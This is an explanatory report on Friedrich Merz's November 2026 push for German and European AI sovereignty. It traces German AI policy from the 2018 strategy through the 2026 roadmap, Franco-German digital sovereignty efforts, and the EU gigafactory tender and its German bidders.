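# Friedrich Merz's November 2026 call for Germany and Europe to build their own AI faster

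## The speech in brief, and what a reader needs to know first

On 2 November 2026, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz told a government conference in Berlin that Germany and Europe must build their own artificial intelligence (AI) faster or become dependent on outside providers. He argued that countries that do not control the technology will rely more and more on those that do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*, cites Reuters as reporting that Merz called digital sovereignty "a truly existential question" and said Germany must avoid complete dependence on others, whatever it takes.

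Merz wants German companies to stay competitive by continuing to use foreign AI models until German and European ones are good enough. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital-rights group that is critical of this dual strategy, describes it in *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026).

On the same day, the government released *KI-Nation Deutschland 2030* (the AI Nation report), written by its AI task force, which was made up only of federal ministries and had begun work in July. The report warns that roughly the next year and a half will decide whether Germany keeps up in AI (dpa-AFX, *'Zeitfenster schließt sich bald'*, 2026). It also sets out 18 key measures, which Hesse (2026) sorts into five fields in *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden*. The plan's aim is a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030 that has narrowed the gap with the United States and China (*Bundesregierung legt neuen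 KI-Fahrplan vor*, 2026).

### The people, the ministry and the summit

Merz has been chancellor since May 2025, leading a coalition of the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party and the Social Democrats. He also chairs the CDU, whose own write-up emphasises a different part of the speech than Reuters did. Kerl (2026), in *Merz*, presents the central message as being that AI must follow human values. Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary for the news site netzpolitik.org, quotes Merz's remark that politics should keep to the rhythm of human life, but complains that most of the rest of the speech was about the hope that a technology can solve all kinds of problems.

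Karsten Wildberger, the Digital Minister, ran Ceconomy, the parent company of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn, until Merz brought him into the cabinet. In a speech printed in the federal government's bulletin in March, well before the summit, he said that Germany must not only buy and use AI but also build it (Bundesregierung, 2026).

His department is the Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation, or Digital Ministry, which Merz's government created in 2025. Wildberger (2026) said in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger* that after one year it had 550 staff from six ministries, having started with seven people and an empty office. Half of its task is administrative reform, and the other half includes much of what Merz spoke about. In a New Year letter for 2026, the ministry (BMDS) listed a common technical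 infrastructure for federal, state and local government, a strategy for data centres, and work on AI gigafactories, the European Union's name for very large, partly publicly backed data centres for AI. The state would be an anchor customer for these, a large and dependable early buyer whose orders make it worthwhile for suppliers to build.

The conference was the Digital Summit (*Digital-Gipfel*), the government's meeting on digital policy, held on 2 and 3 November under the theme "Shaping AI: safe, sovereign, competitive". The ministry expected digital ministers from Europe and Canada, European Commission officials, and people from business, research and civil society, as EconoTimes reported in *Germany Opens Berlin Digital Summit With AI Safety and Competition on Agenda* (2026). The news agency dpa reported more than 1,000 guests in *Friedrich Merz News*. Earlier digital policy had covered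 much besides AI, such as online access to public offices. Kai Dittmann of the civil-rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte told Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, that such questions had too little room at a summit devoted almost entirely to AI.

### What an AI service consists of

Merz defined AI at the summit as "automated problem-solving competence" (Euronews, *Merz*, 2026). Companies that buy AI are buying a service, which usually depends on several suppliers.

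When an employee types a question into an assistant on a work computer, they are using an application. It adds instructions and perhaps some company documents to the question, then sends everything over the network to a general model. The model is a very large set of numbers used to calculate the answer from the text, one word fragment at a time. Specialised chips do this arithmetic. Thousands of them are housed together in a data centre, which needs a strong power connection and cooling. A cloud company normally rents out this computing by the hour and supplies the software that keeps it running.

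Each of these layers can belong to a different company in a different country.

| Layer | Who leads | What a German firm typically buys from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia (United States) designs most AI chips; TSMC (Taiwan) manufactures them | Nvidia processors, usually inside servers that someone else owns |
| Data centres and power | The United States, with China second | Servers, and often space in a site with a foreign operator; land and electricity are local |
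| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Rented computing, storage and hosting |
| General models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Access to a US model, by subscription or by the amount of text processed |
| Applications | US companies in office and programming tools; Germany's SAP is among the leaders in business software | Office assistants and programming tools |

German industry is strongest in applications, at the bottom of this table, and in some of the machinery used to make the chips at the top. It imports most in the middle rows.

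### Frontier models, open-weight models and computing capacity

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. The term has no fixed threshold, so a model can drop out of the class within months without changing. *Cybernation Deutschland KI Roadmap*, by the German cybersecurity research centre ATHENE, describes frontier models as top-class base models. It estimated in September 2025 that training a large base model costs between €30 million and several hundred million euros. Training sets the model's numbers, known as parameters or weights, by adjusting them over enormous quantities of text, images and code.

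Most developers of frontier models keep the parameters on their own servers and sell only access. Customers send in questions and get back answers, but never hold the model itself. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie warns in *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) that Germany's one-sided reliance on a few US providers of such models is a geopolitical danger and moves value creation and know-how to those providers.

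An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it and train it further for a particular purpose. The developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else holds, or force its owner to update it. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because the developer may well keep the training data and methods secret, and some licences restrict commercial use. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have published many of the strongest open-weight models, and France's Mistral is the best-known European publisher. If a Chinese open-weight model runs on a server in Stuttgart, the server's operator controls that copy rather than the developer, though the operator may still have reasons to distrust how the developer trained it.

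AI computing capacity is the processing power of the specialised chips installed to train and run AI models. Analysts can express it as a number of Nvidia H100s, a well-known chip, because one newer chip may have the processing power of several older ones. They can also measure the electrical power available to the computing equipment, in gigawatts, which is useful to planners because the grid connection often delays a project.

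Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer, in a report on the Digital Ministry's website, use both units to work out how much Germany might need by the end of 2028:

| Ambition | H100 equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in some areas | 850,000 | 0.8 gigawatts |
| Use AI in all areas | 3.4 million | 3.4 gigawatts |
| Use AI in all areas and train German frontier models | 6 million | 5.9 gigawatts |

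The figures work out to about one kilowatt per H100 equivalent. Training AI domestically adds 2.6 million H100 equivalents, more than two-fifths of the highest total. The rest depends on how deeply firms and public offices adopt AI. The government has high hopes for adoption, and its research ministry, BMFTR (2026), wants a tenth of German economic output to be AI-based by 2030.

Germany aims to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030, Stanciuc reports. The version of the data centre strategy before the Bundestag sets a slightly different target of at least four times the present capacity for AI and high-performance computing combined. High-performance computing is the kind of supercomputing that weather services and physicists use. Both targets are multiples, so readers need to know the starting capacity to judge them. Capacity counted by location also includes data centres in Germany that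 foreign companies own.

### Digital sovereignty, and three things it is easy to confuse with it

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state and its firms to choose, run and change the digital technology they rely on without another party's permission. A firm can import a product and remain sovereign over it if it could switch to another supplier or keep the product running without the seller. Sovereignty comes in degrees, and a firm may have plenty of it in one layer of its technology and none in another.

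**Autarky** is a stronger condition: making everything oneself and importing nothing. In AI no country comes close. Nvidia needs TSMC to manufacture its chips, TSMC needs lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and ASML needs mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Merz's wording on 2 November leaves it somewhat unclear which of the two he means. Reuters reports him as saying that Germany should aim to develop and operate its own technology across the whole supply chain, from hardware to software, which taken literally is close to autarky. The German sentence that the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie quotes is about being able to *steer* technologies along the whole value chain, independently and securely, and a country can steer many technologies it has not made. Merz also named Canada and France as like-minded partners, so he can hardly mean that Germany should do it alone. The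 government's expert commission on research and innovation (EFI) is more modest still. Its *Jahresgutachten 2026* (2026) advises avoiding technological dependence and having the *central* elements of value creation in Europe.

**Data protection** concerns what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets most of the rules. A German company can comply with them while running entirely on foreign technology, and having German engineers build the whole system does not guarantee compliance. Much industrial data, such as vibration readings from a machine, is not about people, so these rules do not cover it, even if the company depends heavily on the software that analyses it.

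**Storing data in Europe** determines the data's physical location and, to some extent, which authorities and courts can reach it. But under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can still order a US provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the provider stores it. Storage in Europe also doesn't give the customer any control over the model that processes the data.

A hypothetical pump manufacturer with 400 employees uses a US frontier model to help its service department answer customers' technical questions. The firm is part of the Mittelstand, the small and medium-sized, often family-owned firms that account for much of German industry. The model runs in a US cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt, and the manufacturer's data never leave Germany. Which layers does the firm control?

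It controls the application, because its own staff wrote the program that searches the manuals and sends the question to the model, and they can rewrite it at any time. It also owns the manuals and thirty years of repair records, without which the answers would be of little use.

The pump manufacturer does not control the model and cannot inspect its parameters or keep a copy. When the provider retires a version, the firm has to move to the next one and test its answers again. If the provider closes the account or the US government restricts exports, the assistant stops working that day. The firm has a contract with the cloud company and could in principle leave, but it would have to rebuild whatever relies on that company's own tools. The data centre is in Germany, uses the German grid and is subject to German law, but the firm has no say in how the operator runs it, or over the chips inside.

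So the firm may be fully compliant on data protection, with all its data in Frankfurt, and still control only one layer of five.

If the firm switches to an open-weight model on a German hosting company's servers, it has its own copy of the model, which it can adapt and move to another host if the current one disappoints. The host still depends on Nvidia for chips, but a cutoff would take longer to cause harm. Installed chips keep working if deliveries stop, so an export ban would hurt the host mainly when it wanted to expand or replace old equipment. The drawbacks are that the open-weight model will probably be weaker than the best US one, and that someone at the firm or the host now has to know how to run it.

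## German AI policy from the 2018 strategy to June 2026

### A strategy built around research, 2018 to 2024

Angela Merkel's government adopted a national AI strategy in November 2018 under the slogan "AI made in Germany". The strategy aimed to make Germany and Europe a leading location for AI and to steer the technology towards the common good. The government promised €3 billion for it by 2025, along with 100 new professorships. In December 2020 it updated the strategy, raising the sum to €5 billion with money from its pandemic stimulus package and giving more weight to climate protection and fighting epidemics.

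The OECD assessed the strategy's results in *OECD-Bericht zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2024). The report drew partly on a research programme funded by the German government, which is a reason to discount its praise a little and take its criticism seriously. In the summary, the OECD judges the strategy by publications, skilled workers and AI use, but gives no figure for how much of the promised money the ministries had spent.

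The strategy did best on research. German institutions had become some of the world's leading publishers of AI research, and the country had attracted specialists. The OECD found more to criticise in how research was turned into products and put to use. Companies were using AI more but needed help to work out where it would be profitable. Start-ups needed more support to grow. Uncertainty about data protection and a shortage of industrial data held developers back. Public authorities ran their AI projects separately and had often digitised little else.

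The 2018 strategy predated ChatGPT by four years. Its six fields were people, research, transfer into applications, working life, regulation and society. Computing infrastructure was not among them, so the OECD added it as a separate subject. The OECD called Germany's computing capacity solid, particularly for research, but recommended a full estimate of what the country had and would need. Its broadest recommendation was a new strategic vision, with coordination at the highest political level.

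### Merz takes up sovereignty, autumn 2025

Merz first tried to solve the coordination problem by creating the Digital Ministry, but this only partly worked because three ministries were writing AI policy at once. The research ministry kept the AI research programmes, and the coalition agreement gave the economy ministry an expert commission on AI and competition.

On 26 September 2025, Merz told a summit in Berlin that Germany still depended far too much on American software and that Europe should pay more attention to its own data centres. The summit's host, the Schwarz Group, owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland but also sells cloud services, so it had a commercial interest in what he said. His reason was that the United States, in his view, no longer observed rules and had changed so fundamentally that the next election would not reverse it (Murray, 2025, *Germany's Merz says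 Europe still far too dependent on software from US*).

A month later, on 29 October, he launched the High-Tech Agenda, which the cabinet had adopted in July. It concentrates research funding on six technologies: AI, quantum technology, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral energy, and climate-neutral transport. The state and business together are to spend at least 3.5% of GDP on research and development by 2030. The government promised a roadmap with milestones for each technology.

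Merz (2025) opened *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz zum Auftakt der Hightech-Agenda Deutschland* with a line from the economist Philippe Aghion, who had just won a Nobel prize: Europe must not let the United States and China alone determine the technological future. Merz said that other powers were already exploiting one-sided dependencies, and that Europe needed technological sovereignty, at least wherever it could achieve it. He said that German research was excellent, but that the country was poor at turning it into products and that promising start-ups moved abroad when they needed capital to grow. This is close to what the OECD had found a year earlier.

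Merz also said that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had advised him in Davos that Germans should talk less about data protection and more about using the data of their mid-sized companies. Nadella is a slightly odd authority to cite in a speech about dependence, since a company like Microsoft would be well placed to sell the tools for using that data. Merz repeated the story the following May.

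Other speakers that day were less pessimistic about the starting point or had different concerns. heise's *Hightech Agenda* quotes Katharina Morik, founding director of the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning in Dortmund, who pointed to the national AI centres and more than 30 highly rated German companies and said she would not call that being left behind. Wildberger said Germany lacked an "obsession" with succeeding and was too averse to risk. The EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, regretted that a planned European fund for fast-growing companies still had no German anchor investor.

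### The Berlin summit of 18 November 2025

Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed in August 2025 to hold a summit on European digital sovereignty. Ministers from 23 EU countries came to Berlin for it on 18 November, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025).

Both leaders named the United States and China as the powers Europe had to catch up with. Merz described the two as locked in a systemic rivalry and said that Europe could not leave the field to them. Hallam and Jones (2025), in *Germany news*, report that he again limited the goal of sovereignty to areas where it was "possible and achievable". He opposed virtual walls around Europe and doubted that politicians could create sovereignty through regulation or subsidies. He accepted that digital sovereignty would cost money but said that "the costs of digital dependence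 are even higher" (AFP, *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'*, 2025).

Macron was blunter, saying that Europe did not want to be the client of large American or Chinese providers and calling this a refusal to be a vassal. He argued that China reserves its market for Chinese companies and Americans strongly prefer American ones, so Europe should prefer its own too, above all in public contracts. Before the summit, a senior French official had said it was not about confrontation with either country.

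Macron wanted buyers to choose a European product wherever one existed. Merz preferred to begin with the state as anchor customer, though heise's *Sovereignty Summit* notes that he did not reject "Buy European" clauses in public procurement. He did not think the government could dictate to companies, but he asked them to consider who holds the master key to the software they buy. He promised "sovereign digital workplaces" for the federal administration within three years and left open whether that meant giving up Microsoft Office. Parts of the Chancellery were already using openDesk, an open-source alternative.

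They agreed more easily on regulation. Both wanted simpler EU rules and wanted the EU to apply its competition law for large digital platforms to cloud services. They had no common position on a digital tax, partly because Merz's government had not worked out what a levy on platforms should look like or how Washington might react.

### Eighteen partnerships and €12 billion

In his New Year letter to staff, Wildberger listed the summit among the ministry's successes of 2025, "with 18 partnerships and twelve billion euros" of investment. According to AFP, the 18 new partnerships together brought in roughly €1 billion, not the €12 billion the letter seems to suggest. The €12 billion is a separate sum that companies pledged for Europe's digital future, which Merz announced without details.

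The other €11 billion may be the Schwarz Group's spending on a data centre, though this is an inference. heise's *European Digital Summit* lists that spending among the announcements in Berlin, and the business newspaper Handelsblatt put the project at €11 billion. If the government did count it, one retailer's data centre made up most of the €12 billion total, and the partnerships about a twelfth.

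The count of 18 came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a private group of European companies. General Catalyst, a US venture capital firm, leads it, according to the initiative's website. The group had asked the European Commission to suspend key parts of the EU's AI law for two years, so it had interests in Berlin beyond the deals.

Kerkmann and Bomke (2025), in *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"*, list the most important company plans for Handelsblatt:

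| Companies | What they announced |
|---|---|
| SAP and Bleu (France) | Help each other in a crisis, for example by detecting cyberattacks |
| Helsing and Mistral | Extend their work on military AI, such as target recognition |
| Rheinmetall, MBDA and Spread AI | Speed up the development and approval of weapons systems |
| Rheinmetall and Iceeye (Finland) | A joint venture for radar satellites |
| Mercedes and Black Forest Labs | AI-generated images for marketing and design |
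| Allianz and Parloa | AI agents for customer service |
| Nextcloud | €250 million over five years for its office software, including AI functions |

Three of the six partnerships in this list are military. Some extend existing cooperation, and none is a plan to train a general frontier model. People also used the word "sovereign" loosely, as in the SAP entry. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud was to offer public authorities Microsoft services from 2026, run in SAP's data centres, out of reach of American authorities. That protects the data and gives a German company control of the operation, but the software still comes from Microsoft.

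The most important deal for the state was between SAP, Mistral and the French and German governments. BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025) describes plans for administrative software with built-in AI, automatic invoice checking, and assistants for civil servants and for citizens filling in forms. The four parties promised to sign a binding framework agreement that would settle the financing by mid-2026, and to put selected applications into use between 2026 and 2030.

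By June 2026, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had spoken of this partnership's first use cases. The German press release that quotes her does not mention a signed agreement, and it is unclear whether the parties met their own deadline. The companies also had customers for their combined products. Mistral AI's *SAP and Mistral* (2026) reports an 80% reduction in repetitive support queries, but this is a vendor's figure from a sales page, and the customer named there, Swiss Federal Railways, is outside the two countries that sponsored the partnership.

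There is little evidence either way on the other deals in the list. The satellite venture and Nextcloud's five-year programme would not have finished within a year. A marketing department can start using an image generator within weeks, but that would tell us little about sovereignty.

The German state did buy from domestic suppliers elsewhere. ERP Today's *SAP and Deutsche Telekom Put Sovereign AI at the Center* describes a deal under which the two companies bring AI to the Deutschland-Stack, the common technical infrastructure for German public offices. The deal is closer to what Merz meant by an anchor customer than most of the companies' announcements on stage at the summit.

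The German and French governments followed up on 17 June 2026 with a joint paper that defines digital sovereignty as the capability and capacity "to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies including hardware" independently and securely. The paper's text appears in BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026).

The paper breaks this down into six dimensions: enforcing one's own rules, technical skill, value created in Europe, data protection, the ability to switch suppliers, and resilient infrastructure. One criterion is that the provider's top holding company should have its headquarters in the EU or, under certain conditions, in a trusted partner country. A US cloud provider with a data centre in Frankfurt would meet that criterion only if the United States counted as trusted. But strength in one dimension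 can make up for weakness in another, depending on how critical the service is, which leaves much room for argument about any particular product.

The paper is not binding. It excludes defence, sets no conditions for private purchasing and requires no public spending. It was intended for the European Commission to use in forthcoming laws, so its effect depends on whether the Commission does so. The two governments also revived a joint forum, which is to compile a catalogue of sovereign products and develop a method for assessing critical dependencies.

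Blankertz (2025), in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, complained the day after the summit that it had avoided the trade war and any meaningful confrontation with the United States. The record since then mostly supports her criticism. The governments have defined dependence more carefully, but the example they cite of reducing it is a set of first use cases from one partnership.

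Around the end of 2025, the Digital Ministry also claimed a digital alliance with Canada as a success. Wildberger's letter gives no terms for the alliance and lists putting it "on a solid footing" among the tasks for 2026, so it was still mainly a statement of intent.

### Advice to leave the scaling race, April 2026

In April 2026, the economy ministry's commission on competition and AI (Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz) published its report, *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit*, which contains 20 recommendations. The commission's 15 members came from companies such as Siemens, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, and from universities and start-ups. Its co-chairs were the competition lawyer Rupprecht Podszun, Rolf Schumann of the Schwarz Group's digital arm, and Sebastian Thrun, a computer scientist at Stanford. The commission cut its own deadline from a year to six months.

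In the most interesting one, the commission argued that Germany should turn away from the race to build ever larger models, because that race consumes enormous amounts of energy and capital, Germany has structural disadvantages in it, and foreign competitors are already far ahead. It said the state should instead invest in fields where German science and industry can reinforce each other, an approach it called leapfrogging. Its examples were algorithms that need fewer resources, AI that combines different kinds of data with industrial expertise, and applications built on data that only German companies hold.

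There is a good case for this, because Germany's industrial data are hard for an American laboratory to obtain and its electricity is expensive. But an application built on someone else's model still depends on that model's supplier, and Merz had been warning about such dependence since September. The commission partly addressed this by asking for European data centres and cloud software, expanded gradually as demand grew, and by telling public buyers to prefer open-source products where these work equally well at a reasonable cost.

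It also wanted the state to guarantee that demand by having federal, state and local governments and publicly owned companies pool their orders and commit to being anchor customers for European AI infrastructure. Several commission members worked for companies that would compete for those orders. Podszun wrote that interests had naturally overlapped, though he did not consider this improper.

The largest sum in the report is about €300 billion between 2026 and 2035 for a sovereign wealth fund like Norway's and Singapore's. That is 60 times the AI money promised in 2020, although the fund would invest in other fields too. The commission also asked for at least a tenth of defence spending to go to AI and other disruptive technologies. The defence budget is due to reach €152 billion by 2029, so a tenth would be about €15 billion a year.

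Podszun's introduction, for which he alone takes responsibility, is more critical of the government than the recommendations are. He recalled that when the commission discussed an idea, someone would regularly object that a strategy or programme for it already existed. He thought that Germany had enough strategy papers and clever ideas but lacked priorities, and that responsibility got lost between Brussels, Berlin, the states and individual departments. He cited France as an example to follow, because Macron had made AI a personal priority and appointed a single envoy for it.

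### The roadmap, and two speeches by Merz

One month later the research ministry produced another strategy paper. On 20 May 2026 the cabinet discussed the roadmaps for the High-Tech Agenda, and the one for AI contains more dates and numbers than anything the government had published on the subject before. These are the main targets in BMFTR's *Technologie-Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026):

| By | Target |
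|---|---|
| 2027 | Access to a powerful general AI model in Germany |
| 2028 | At least three European frontier AI laboratories; an AI gigafactory running in Germany |
| 2029 | More than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers using AI in their core processes |
| 2030 | A frontier model developed in Germany, or in Europe with German participation |
| 2030 | 4,000 AI start-ups, four times as many as in 2025 |
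| 2030 | At least four times the computing capacity for AI and high-performance computing |
| 2030 | A tenth of economic output based on AI |

The last target is the most prominent and the hardest to check. It has eight milestones, with indicators such as the number of AI products and the share of women in AI professions, but none of them measources the share of output based on AI. Measuring that would first require defining "based on AI". If a carmaker plans its shifts with an AI tool, all its sales might count, or almost none, depending on the definition.

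The start-up target is easier to check, and perhaps also easier to reach than "fourfold" suggests. The economy minister, Katherina Reiche, wrote in her foreword to the commission's report that founders set up more than 3,500 start-ups in 2025 and that 27% of start-ups had a connection to AI. If that percentage holds for the companies founded that year, about 950 of them were AI start-ups. At that rate, Germany would pass 4,000 AI start-ups before the end of 2030, provided that most of them survived.

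The goal of a frontier model breaks more clearly with the commission's advice. The research ministry lists the model's size among the indicators of success, although the commission had advised Germany to leave the race for size. The contradiction is only partial, because the three laboratories are also supposed to look for more efficient ways of training. One of the next leading AI "models, systems or tools" would meet the target, and German participation in a project elsewhere in Europe would be enough. A footnote makes every federal measure in the roadmap subject to available budget funds.

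Merz spoke to the electrical and digital industry association, ZVEI, on the day the roadmaps went to cabinet (Merz 2026, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie (ZVEI)*). Using the roadmap's wording, he said he wanted Germany to become a central player in the next generation of AI. He named industrial data and research as German advantages and took credit for pushing the EU to exempt machinery from most of its AI law.

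In his speech to the industry federation's annual conference on 23 June, Merz made computing capacity central, calling it the backbone of modern value creation (Merz, 2026, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Tag der Industrie*). He repeated the fourfold target, confirmed that Germany would bid for a gigafactory, and said the new capacity should be used to develop European *Speerspitzen-KI* (spearhead AI), among other things. He also admitted that Germany's need to catch up in developing and using digital technology was large and still growing.

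In the same speech he said he had changed his mind about the term "technological sovereignty", which two years earlier he would have used only with great reluctance, if at all. *Toward European Digital Sovereignty*, a paper from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, had described the same change in Germany as a whole, which it said had long been reluctant to embrace the idea.

He did not take up the €300 billion fund. He pointed instead to a €1 billion fund of funds for growing companies, state guarantees for private investment, and a planned funded pension that would collect at least €30 billion a year. Over ten years, these contributions would add up to the sum the commission had in mind, but they belong to future pensioners, and only some of the money would go into German technology companies.

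### Which ideas reached November 2026

The November speech kept the fourfold computing target almost unchanged, along with the plan for European frontier models, which became half of the dual strategy, and the choice of France and Canada as partners. The name also had a precursor in AI NATION, a support programme for AI start-ups described in the roadmap, with hubs in Berlin, Munich and Darmstadt. The CDU's emphasis on human values in November goes back further, to the 2018 strategy, which promised to steer AI towards the common good.

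German AI policy gave less attention to working life by 2026. It had been one of the six fields in 2018, and the OECD discussed training and consulting employees before AI is introduced at work. The 2026 roadmap's four goals cover value creation, capacity, innovation and health care, and the commission left the labour market out of its remit.

The government also decided against leapfrogging. Its advisers had told it to leave the race, but it wants its own frontier models and has decided to compete in at least part of it.

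In October and November 2025, Merz wanted sovereignty where Europe could achieve it, and the Chancellery explained that this did not mean self-sufficiency. He set no such limit in the remarks that Reuters reported a year later.

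## European laws and computing projects, 2025 to 2026

Merz spoke of Germany and Europe together, and much of what he wants depends on the EU. EU law limits how the German government may subsidise data centres and which suppliers its ministries may favour, and it determines what personal data developers may use to train AI. The German plan of November 2026 contains almost nothing about this law.

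By early December 2026, the European tender for AI gigafactories had no winner, and the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set sovereignty rules for public buyers, was still a proposal. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would loosen data protection and AI law, was further along, at least the half on AI.

### AI gigafactories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, opened a call for bids for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It plans up to seven sites and hopes they will attract more than €20 billion in private investment, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

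The EU and participating states will buy computing time at the sites rather than build or own them. The Council of the EU wrote this approach into the law in place of the Commission's original procurement rules. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the EU pays in instalments over five years, starting when the site opens, and the participating states must at least match its money. The EU's share may not exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so if the states contribute the same amount, public money covers at most about a third of that cost. The consortium must pay for the rest of the equipment, as well as the building, the site and all running costs. A government can buy more time, but state aid rules apply to the extra money.

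There are two sizes of site:

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing equipment after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money per site, opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, expansion, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

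Germany is in the group for large sites, together with Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, as Agence Europe reports.

JUPITER in Jülich, the most powerful machine in the EU's existing network of AI factories, has about 24,000 H100 equivalents. A large gigafactory would be much bigger, but still small compared with what Germany may need. All seven sites together, at their minimum full size, would have 600,000 H100 equivalents, fewer than the 850,000 in the lowest of the three scenarios for 2028 that Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer worked out for Germany alone. Bidders may build bigger, but the EU won't pay more if they do.

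*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) points out that only about €1 billion of a €30 billion programme is committed. The EU's contribution could reach €5 billion, but the other €4 billion depends on its 2028 to 2034 budget, which the member states and the Parliament have yet to agree on. Matching national money brings the firm total to about €2 billion. For one large site, that means €400 million, or 8 to 10% of the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC JU expects a gigafactory to cost at minimum.

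The €1 billion upper limit on EU funding for a large site may also be hard to reach. Because of the 17% cap, the site would need almost €5.9 billion worth of computing equipment to receive the full amount, more than EuroHPC JU's minimum estimate for an entire gigafactory.

#### How EuroHPC JU picks a winner

Governments commit money to AI gigafactories before they know which bids will win. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, member states have no role in the evaluation, and a government whose country gets no site owes nothing. Merz can therefore promise a German bid, and his government can commit money to one, but it cannot choose which German company wins.

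Independent experts help score each bid, with 40% of the score for technical quality, 40% for financial feasibility and 20% for likely impact. A bid needs at least 60 points out of 100 to proceed. For bids that do, a formula combines this score with the scale of the site, the services it offers and the price of the computing time. EuroHPC JU's governing board then makes the award.

A company under European control must lead each consortium. The site's operating data must stay in the EU, under the law of a member state, and qualified staff in the EU must run the critical systems. The operator should also be using a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software within four years of the site's opening. European chips are encouraged but not required, which is realistic because there is no European equivalent of Nvidia's. To secure the hardware, the Commission signed letters of intent with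 the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

American companies can also join a consortium, since firms from OECD countries are eligible, and a large US cloud company may rent part of a site as an anchor customer. The services it sells from there do not have to meet the site's sovereignty conditions, although the operator must still screen the end users. In March, the German AI industry association, KI Bundesverband (2026), had asked EuroHPC JU to disqualify any consortium in which non-European cloud giants hold a dominant position. The rule on European leadership partly meets this request, but a gigafactory could comply with every rule and still run on American chips, with an American cloud company as its biggest tenant.

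#### The German bids

At the launch, the best-known German contenders were Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the digital arm of the Schwarz Group (Rhein-Zeitung, *Digitale Souveränität*, 2026). Polarise, a cloud provider in Düsseldorf, said in August that it planned to bid as part of a consortium (Polarise, 2026). By October, the Essen construction group Hochtief was preparing a bid of its own.

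Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that by November Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, was "somewhat disappointed" by the tender and had not decided whether to invest. Höttges said that Germany absolutely needed a gigafactory but Telekom did not, and that the company wanted one only if it could make money with it.

He complained that Telekom could now expect public buyers to use at most 10 to 15% of the capacity, down from the 30 to 35% it had originally expected. He also said that operators had to keep 60% of their capacity free for the public sector, which would leave expensive machines idle.

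The 60% looks like a misreading. In the tender, it applies only to the time public buyers purchase at a large site, which they will split between platforms where developers build and train models (60%) and ready-made AI services (40%). The first complaint is more convincing, because the public contribution is tied to the cost of the equipment, while the operator must also recover the cost of the building, electricity and staff. Before the call, EuroHPC JU had also said that bidders could choose upfront public funding. The final tender offers only payments for computing time, starting once the site is open, so investors must finance construction before receiving any public money.

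Telekom's AI data centre in Munich opened in February and sold out within months, and the company is doubling the number of chips there for just under €250 million. This suggests that German industry will pay for domestic computing, but a gigafactory is a much larger risk because it needs far more capacity. The Munich site will have 20 megawatts after the expansion, and a large gigafactory needs at least 150.

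Seyfferth (2026), in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*, cites a Handelsblatt report that Vodafone and the German hosting company Ionos were leaving Hochtief's AI consortium. The news came out on 3 December, the closing date for bids for large sites. It is unclear which German groups ultimately bid.

The timetable has slipped more than once. EuroHPC JU first planned to open the call in February 2026 or later, and then set a deadline of 12 November for all bids. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027, because some member states had not finished their budgets. At the launch, EuroHPC JU expected to choose the winners in early 2027. Winners have up to 18 months after signing the contract to open their sites. A German consortium that needed the full 18 months would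 have to sign by June 2027 to meet the research ministry's target of a gigafactory running in Germany in 2028, which leaves hardly any room for another delay.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

Like the gigafactories, the Cloud and AI Development Act is partly meant to increase computing capacity. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, with measures intended to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years (WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026)). Its more contentious part concerns what public authorities buy.

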